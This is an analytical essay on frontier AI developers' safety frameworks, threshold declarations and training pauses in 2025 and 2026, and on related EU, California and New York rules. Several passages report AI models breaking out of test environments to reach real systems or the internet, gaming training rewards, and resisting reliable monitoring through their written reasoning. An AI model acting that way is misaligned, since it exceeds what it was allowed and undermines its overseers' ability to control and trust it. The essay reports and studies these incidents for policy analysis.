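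Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", in a system card dated the day before the amendment. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card covers only that model, while the filing is about where the research is going.

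This seems to support Karnofsky, though there are other possible explanations. Less than nine months after Anthropic removed the pause, it declared a threshold very close to the one he had said it was under pressure not to declare, and it did so before any model had clearly crossed it. But its models had become much more capable by then, so it might have had to declare under any policy. The prospectus gave it another reason to declare, because investors can sue a company that leaves out a material risk. Investors may also have been pleased to read that the company's research was accelerating, since faster research sounds like a competitive advantage, unlike a product that helps people make biological weapons.

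The declaration had limited automatic effects. Under the current policy, it commits Anthropic to pursue safety goals that were mostly on its roadmap already and to have an outside expert review its Risk Reports. Whether Anthropic must delay anything depends on what it knows about its rivals. The training delay that Amodei announced later that month was voluntary.

### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

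These cases involve two different rules. A developer can promise to act when it has shown that a model is dangerous, or when it can't rule out that it is. The choice matters most when test results are inconclusive, as they have been for biology and AI research.

Imagine 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and tests that give the following results. (The numbers are made up.)

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
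|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence of danger | 6 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 13 | 39 |
| Clear evidence of safety | 1 | 40 |

If the developer acts only on clear evidence of danger, it acts on 7 models, including 1 false alarm, and misses 14 dangerous models. If it acts whenever it can't rule danger out, it acts on 59 models, including 40 false alarms, and misses 1 dangerous model. The more cautious rule catches 13 more dangerous models and adds 39 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

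A miss that might help someone start an epidemic is surely more than three times as bad as adding filters needlessly. It is less obvious that a miss is that much worse than stopping needlessly for years, and the developer in the example would have to stop for more than half of its models. The inconclusive row also tends to grow, because tests can rule a danger out only while models fail them. A developer whose models pass nearly every test can rule out very little, so a strict promise to pause whenever danger can't be ruled out would come close to a promise to stop. Someone who thinks the danger is extinction may accept that, but a company that expected a few short delays will be strongly tempted to decide that it can rule the danger out after all.

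Anthropic's current policy uses sensitive triggers mainly where the consequence is cheap. For AI systems that might sabotage the company's own work, it is enough that serious sabotage is *plausible*, and what follows is a duty to describe the systems and the monitoring in public reports. The threshold for novel biological weapons has become harder to meet in one respect. In version 3.0 it covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support, but by version 3.4 a model had to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. (Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it.)

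A developer could tie different consequences to different amounts of evidence, using filters and reports when it can't rule out danger and pausing when the evidence is stronger. Anthropic has similarly suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research might trigger milder safeguards, but it has not yet added any such thresholds. The old AI R&D-4 was roughly this kind of threshold.

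### The case for waiting

Developers have fair reasons not to declare a threshold crossed as soon as they have doubts. A false alarm can lead classifiers to block biologists' ordinary questions, and can occupy safety staff who could have worked on a danger with better evidence behind it. These effects can also last. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 proved harmless, but it has since promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. That promise is probably wise, given how much better the models have become, but it shows that a provisional precaution can become permanent before anyone has settled whether the original worry was justified.

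No one has shown that Anthropic knew a model had crossed a threshold and hid it. The company activated ASL-3 when it could have kept arguing over whether it was needed, wrote sabotage reports that its policy did not yet require, and based its November declaration on a forecast. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in September 2026, even though its framework called for a halt at that rating. Developers therefore do not always deny crossing thresholds.

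Anthropic's declarations don't rule out the theory that developers are less willing to declare a threshold crossed when that would force a pause. Anthropic made each declaration when it had safeguards ready or when the declaration did not require a long pause. It never had to declare one of the higher thresholds crossed while its old policy still required a pause at that threshold. If it had, the people making the decision would also have had to explain the pause to customers and investors.

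METR's November review suggests that someone other than the developer could decide whether a threshold has been crossed. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, talked to Anthropic's researchers and drew its own conclusions about the pace of progress, which is most of what the AI research threshold depends on. Anthropic redacted much of the published report, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But an outside reviewer with the same access could be given the job of ruling on the threshold, and would lose no revenue by finding that a model had crossed it.

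## What developers did in 2025 and 2026 when safeguards were not ready

No developer seems to have announced a pause in 2025 because its safeguards were late. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections were ready when it activated them that May. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, the company set out how it was strengthening safeguards and testing. Both companies started preparing before the deadline, as the commitments were meant to ensure.

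In 2026 both companies stopped work several times. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The tasks come in "environments", such as a simulated computer system that the model operates. One delay affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

| Developer and start (2026) | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for going on | Who judged it |
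|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Cybersecurity concerns about Claude Mythos | General release | About four months | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training tasks | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Each repaired environment passes a new review | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face break-in | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
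| OpenAI, summer | The same break-in | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during cyber tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the environments, some of them longer | New monitoring, and manual review of some environments | Anthropic, with a METR review planned |
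| OpenAI, 7 August | Critical cyber capability not ruled out | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Varied by task | The work meets the new controls | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | RL training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, tighter network limits, better monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unclear | OpenAI |
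| Anthropic, autumn | No incident; a higher standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Anthropic |

Only the 7 August halt began with a capability threshold in a safety framework. Most of the other halts followed problems that had already occurred.

### The halt that began with a threshold

After several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

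This is the closest any developer has come to the implied pause. The company stopped work when some of the safeguards were missing and the capability might have been present, without waiting for proof that it was.

The halt covered only part of the work. OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and controls. On a strict reading, every attempt to make Astra more capable should have stopped. However, OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical. It could also argue that it had already specified the necessary controls, because it was putting a list of them in place when it made the announcement. The loosest reading required only that the controls be specified, but OpenAI kept the paused work on hold until they were operating. On 18 August, it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

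On 1 September, OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The release began two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI gave some evidence for its judgement. In a test using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but a determined user can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

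1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also had separate classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, so this figure greatly overstates what an attacker could expect. But it shows that the case for release depended on those other layers, and OpenAI's post gave no comparable success rate for them. The company also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, so the deployment pause continued for the most dangerous uses after the model went on sale.

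OpenAI had promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test what Astra could do, but it decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

### What stopped after the July break-in

OpenAI had stopped a good deal of work before it suspected Astra was Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the first shutdown to 20 July, when the company turned off a service that its training runs used. OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

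The two-week pause in RL training was part of this response. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Axios reported that the company insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Chief executive Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

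The dates suggest that the threshold didn't cause the two-week pause. If the pause started on 20 July, it ended around 3 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In September, the company said the pause followed the incident.

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer because it first wanted evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The run went ahead on 28 August, at most 39 days after the July shutdown. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the monitoring relied on reading a model's written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others had found to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,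 said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

The pause disrupted OpenAI's work, but much of its research continued. In September, the company acknowledged that the pause had not halted all research, but presented it as proof that it kept its commitment to slow or stop whenever it found that going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. Under that commitment, stopping depends on OpenAI's judgement of the risk rather than on a model reaching a defined capability. The defined capabilities had not required a stop in July. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved in the break-in, so whichever models were responsible had a rating at which the framework did not call for a halt to development.

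The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, so a developer could have followed them perfectly and still been surprised by what models did in the incident without being asked.

### Anthropic's paused tests and training tasks

The same thing happened at Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyber tests. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

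Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. By 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testing and most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, said Anthropic's pause seemed smaller than OpenAI's two-week one.

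A developer needs cyber tests to know whether a model is close to a threshold, so if it suspends them but keeps training, the model may get closer to the threshold without the developer noticing. Anthropic reduced this risk by pausing some of the training too, and its own tests soon resumed. But a commitment that depends on tests needs to specify what the developer will do when the tests are too dangerous to run.

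Anthropic had also made smaller pauses earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, and restarted from an earlier copy. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

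The freeze is a good example of a developer pausing part of its work because safeguards had fallen behind. No threshold or public incident forced it. Anthropic suspects that this investment prevented worse failures, but also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, 23 days after restarting the large RL run. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended training, evaluation and other tool-using work on its most capable models.

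OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of these models on 1 October. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems, repaired what they found, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, but *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

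OpenAI resumed its largest run in August, once it believed the new requirements were in place, but had to stop again within a month. It noticed the problem and acted on it, and is probably more careful than a company that would have explained away the second warning. Still, the first condition for resuming was evidently not strict enough to prevent another incident.

Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the public was still relying on the company's word about whether its repairs worked. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).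 These weaknesses were not necessarily the ones that led to the September pause.

### A proposal to make continuing conditional

While its training was paused, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

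Such a rule would reverse the usual default by stopping training until the developer had written down a reason to continue, even if no test had found anything alarming. It would have applied to the models behind the summer's incidents, even though those models did not trigger OpenAI's Critical threshold.

OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. It doubted that developers could yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing the proposal. If the required documentation can fall short of a safety case, a developer might satisfy the rule by describing its precautions without showing that they are enough. The proposal would be much stronger if someone outside the company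 had to accept the documentation before training continued.

### Two models kept from the public

The longest pause of the year delayed the release of Anthropic's Mythos. In early April, the company said it would not release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's report on its later pauses. Amodei has since written that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of the company.

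Anthropic did not stop using or improving its models during those months. Later in the year, it offered customers Claude Fable 5 with cyber safeguards and gave selected partners access to Mythos 5 without them. In 2023, Anthropic had allowed for this kind of partial deployment pause.

Anthropic also had to protect Mythos from theft. By early April it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that the model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

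In METR's 2023 example, a developer with weak security would have to pause development. Anthropic slowed some work to improve its security but didn't announce a halt to training. It had dropped its promise to halt about six weeks earlier, though nothing public shows that Mythos had crossed a threshold that would have required a halt under that promise. The release decision also seems to have had little to do with the written policy, whose main thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research.

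OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the September incident because of worries about the model's conduct. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports the company's explanation that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release the model the following month, so shelving it was a real commercial sacrifice. But customers could still buy the original Astra, which made the cost smaller than if OpenAI had withheld its only leading model.

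### The delay Anthropic chose

Anthropic's reasoning for its autumn delay closely resembled an if-then commitment, although no written threshold required it to stop. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it then had. Anthropic "therefore" delayed pretraining, chiefly to protect the weights better and improve alignment.

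The 2023 policy implied such a delay, but nine months earlier Anthropic had stopped promising to follow that policy. The company also chose the standard, the length of the delay and when to announce it. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

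Anthropic used the time for safety work, moving dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, except for safety and security work, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

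Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay because Anthropic never published the original start date, as Tech Trenches complains. The best outside evidence is the company's prospectus, in which Anthropic told prospective investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. A false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay.

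Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought a six-week delay would cost. The prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier. Some funds also had to buy the stock because an index provider was adding it to its global indexes at the end of the announcement day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its stock market debut. It withheld some newer models from general release until the classifiers against misuse improved.

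### A release that critics say should have waited

The clearest public complaint that a developer ignored its own framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways, and that the company released it without them. If the allegation is right, OpenAI skipped the deployment pause that its framework implied.

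OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability, said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and maintained that it had complied. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked that ability.

OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule all along. But it offered that reading in defence of a model it wanted to release, and OpenAI itself wrote the rule, interpreted it and assessed the model. A developer unsure whether a safeguard is mandatory can settle the question by changing the text before the release, when readers can still object. The complaint shows how a developer can avoid a pause by concluding that the relevant condition has a second part, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI knowingly broke its promise.

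### Stopping while others continued

None of these pauses came near the length that worried Karnofsky. OpenAI stopped RL training for about 14 days in the summer and 11 in September, and the first pause did not cover all training. Together the two pauses took up about a third of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, which is a lot for a company in a close race. Anthropic delayed pretraining of one future model by six weeks or more.

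Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI still stayed paused for another nine days, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week. This is evidence that a leading developer can pause briefly without a rival's agreement or a legal order, even after a competitor has released a new flagship model.

These cases are weaker evidence about what would happen if the work took much longer. OpenAI's repairs were engineering tasks it could finish in days or weeks, and Anthropic expected six weeks to make a useful difference. Neither company had to wait for a scientific advance with no known date. Amodei regards six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, even a six-month pause could erase a company's whole lead. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also called stopping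 or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

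## Whether the commitments made a legally required pause more likely

If a law made every leading developer stop at the same point, each would give up much less by pausing, because none would fall behind the others by obeying. Supporters of if-then commitments expected company promises to lead to such a law, as Hubinger had sketched in his route from voluntary policy to regulation. Critics expected the promises to make such a law less likely, because a government that saw companies policing themselves would feel less need to act, and people who might have campaigned for legal limits would work on company policies instead.

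A law can make companies publish reports, test models and protect whistleblowers without requiring them to halt anything. So to test the two predictions, we need to check whether each law contains a duty to stop.

### The stopping rule in the European Code

The clearest example is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.2 of the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says that signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The institute's scorecard, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), restates this as a "go/no-go" rule.

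On paper this is a conditional pause, and in some ways a better one than the companies wrote for themselves. It covers development as well as release. It also applies when a developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, so the developer must act before reaching the threshold, as it would with a buffer. The developer must then withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole risk assessment before continuing. The measure makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are going ahead.

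However, the developer decides what "acceptable" means. Under Measure 4.1, it defines its own tiers of risk, based on what models can do, and explains why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached, and the developer must leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. Even with these constraints, two signatories with equally capable models could set different criteria, and one could stop while the other continued.

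The Code gives the EU's AI Office more information than the public usually gets. Signatories must show the Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Each framework must estimate when the developer will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. The Office could therefore ask whether the safeguards are likely to be late. Before release, the developer must also send a report justifying its decision to proceed and stating what would make that justification fail.

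### How far the rule binds anyone

The Code is voluntary (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The AI Act is compulsory, but its main duties for the most advanced models are less specific. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping models secure. None of these explicitly requires a developer to stop.

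Developers can show that they meet these duties in some other way, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Those that sign the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

A signatory that ignored Measure 4.2 would therefore not automatically be breaking the law, but it would have to explain how it was mitigating a risk that it had itself found unacceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including through recalls. A recall takes a model off the market but does not stop a training run, so the most enforceable part of the rule is closer to a deployment pause than to a development pause.

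Enforcement also requires enough staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter wrote that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but too few, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not think the world had "gotten close to" regulation that required specific ambitious safeguards or pausing under certain circumstances. A commenter objected that Measure 4.2 of the EU Code of Practice did require this, that developers would use the methods in their own RSPs to judge whether risks were acceptable, and that every major developer had said it would comply. The last claim was wrong about Meta. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing in July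 2025, and that Meta refused.

The commenter read the text correctly, since a rule that lets a developer proceed only under a condition requires it to stop when the condition fails. But Karnofsky was right that no regulator had set the threshold or the safeguards, so a developer can obey Measure 4.2 for years without pausing if its own criteria always allow it to proceed.

The Code may matter most for Anthropic. Its 2026 policy lets it go ahead with a risky model on the grounds that its rivals are doing the same, but as a signatory it would also have to tell the AI Office why the risks were acceptable. Stopping alone might not help if competitors are no safer, but that does not reduce the risk from Anthropic's own model. No such case has become public, and none of the pauses that developers announced in 2026 seems to have been a response to the Code.

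### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred a developer from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. The developer could still have trained and evaluated the model, so the bill would have required a pause in deployment but not in most development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and California later passed a law that did not require a pause.

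A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", and said it uses transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

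SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, though the law sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that violations carry civil penalties. If a company's framework commits it to pausing, California can therefore penalise it for carrying on. The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released about a month after the law took effect, so if OpenAI did break its framework, it may also have broken the law.

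The weakness is that the developer writes the rule it has to obey. The statute lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would hardly notice, although a finding that it had broken the law might concern it.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Before 2026, a company that wrote "we will pause" instead of "we may pause" mainly risked greater damage to its reputation if it carried on. In California, only "we will pause" is now a legal obligation. OpenAI's decision to leave its halt out of the framework it wrote for regulators fits this incentive. Anthropic also dropped its promise less than two months after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change seven months before Newsom signed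 the bill, so the law can't have been the original reason.

New York made a similar change within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, and the final text appears to leave out the ban. It still requires large developers to have a safety framework and follow it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have required any developer to pause in 2026.

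### A record that fits both predictions

Supporters can point out that companies wrote frameworks and legislators then required them. Karnofsky thought that much of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed consisted of a requirement to have something like an RSP. SB 53 also fits his expectation that lawmakers would find it easier to require what developers already did.

The EU Code fits that expectation less well. CSET wrote that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", so its drafters did more than copy what companies were doing. Campos was much happier with the Code than he had been with RSPs, and in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, he described it as a very comprehensive risk-management text that leading developers had signed. But the Code still uses the if-then idea of matching safeguards to capability tiers, and its drafters might have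 found this harder to defend if no company had ever done it.

Critics could argue from the same laws that the commitments made a required pause less likely. Bills that would have prohibited companies from releasing dangerous models failed or lost that provision, while bills that required companies to publish their policies passed. Without company frameworks to fall back on, legislators might have held out for stricter laws. They might also have passed nothing, since both governors were unwilling to accept the stricter versions.

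Nobody can observe what California would have done if Anthropic had never published an RSP, and both accounts predict roughly what happened, so the outcome gives little reason to prefer either. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the question either, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the first RSP. Company frameworks may have shaped the Code, but the Act would have existed without them.

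By the end of 2026, no government had taken the last step in Hubinger's plan, which was to impose a fixed threshold at which every developer would have to stop.

### Whether the commitments used up the effort

In 2026, Habryka concluded that "If-then commitments are dead" and that the work on them had been a huge waste of talent and money. By his account, people worried about AI had two options around 2023. They could ask governments for measures that would slow development directly, or they could ask companies and governments to agree to slow down later if tests found danger. Most chose the second. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would build the tests for the "if", and people inside companies and governments would negotiate the "then". By his rough estimate, 60% of the field's talent and funding went to plans of this kind.

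By direct measures he mainly meant liability for harm, moratoriums on building data centres, licensing, and taxes on AI chips, all of which would take effect without waiting for a test. He was not mainly referring to a sudden pause in 2023, which he had never thought feasible.

A METR staff member replied that the organisation had not taken many experienced people from elsewhere, and counted only two or three current employees who had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed more than a dozen who had been involved in the field for years. The staff member answered that the claim was about full-time technical jobs, which many people on the list had not held, and added that Anthropic had hired far more people who had. Habryka agreed about Anthropic but said he cared at least as much about organisers and communicators, whom a count of technical jobs leaves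 out.

The METR employee also said the organisation's purpose was still broadly to find out how dangerous AI systems are and tell the world. That work is valuable even if nobody ever pauses because of a threshold. For example, METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 informed the public without depending on an if-then commitment.

Karnofsky disputed the history, writing that work on tests for dangerous capabilities had begun before if-then commitments and had almost always attracted more resources, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. When Habryka suggested that about half of the field's talent was at Anthropic and that most of the safety work there revolved around the RSP, Karnofsky said this didn't sound "remotely right". Habryka then lowered his estimate, saying the RSP was responsible for something like 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

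That concession makes the 60% hard to sustain. If half of the field is at Anthropic and the RSP drives at most a fifth of its work, Anthropic contributes

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

of the field's effort. To reach 60%, everyone outside Anthropic would have had to work on if-then commitments. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the first includes funding, but the true share was probably a good deal smaller than Habryka first said.

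Even a smaller share could have mattered if those people would otherwise have campaigned for direct limits. Some would have, but an engineer who joined METR to build tests might just as easily have gone into interpretability research. Habryka's argument depends on how many campaigners the approach diverted, and neither side estimated that number.

The two men also disagreed about which approach had made more progress. Karnofsky counted SB 53 and the EU Code as progress for conditional rules and thought advocacy for an immediate pause had made none. Habryka counted the AI Act as direct regulation, because it imposes duties on all the leading developers at once, without waiting for a dangerous capability to appear. Each is right about part of the European system. Under the Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever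 the model can do, while the Code calls for developers to set tiers by capability. But exceeding the Act's threshold only obliges developers to assess and report, and does not limit the size of their next training run.

### One failed test, several pauses

A law is only one way to make developers stop together. In September 2023, the same month as the first RSP, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a five-step scheme in which one developer's discovery would pause the others too.

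1. Someone tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model and works out why it failed, and developers put adequate safeguards in place.
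5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

This directly addresses the problem that escape clauses were meant to solve, because a rival that has joined the scheme has paused too.

Sharing the trigger makes false alarms more expensive, however. Suppose five developers each test a model, and each harmless model has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one false alarm stops everybody is

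1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Partly for this reason, Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold, but they recognised that one set too high would miss the models the scheme was meant to cover. They did not propose a number. They also saw that a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leading one to hold back its competitors.

They described four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply.

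| Version | What makes developers pause | Who lets them resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | Agreements with an outside auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Law | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least and thought the law should eventually require pausing. Of the versions that didn't need new legislation, they preferred the shared auditor. A company can break a contract between developers and pay the penalty, which might be worthwhile if its model is very profitable.

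Contracts also raise problems under competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next products, a court might treat them as a cartel, and American judges may not accept public benefit as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggested that companies make separate commitments without discussing them, pass warnings through an auditor, avoid sharing commercial secrets, and consult the authorities beforehand. Governments could also grant an exemption, as they have in other industries.

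Safety frameworks already take the legally safest of these forms, because each company publishes its own. A company could in principle add a promise to pause when an auditor reports a dangerous capability in a rival's model. But if it made this promise alone, it would have no assurance that the rival would do the same.

### The 2026 calls and agreements

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came closest to proposing the shared auditor. It called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

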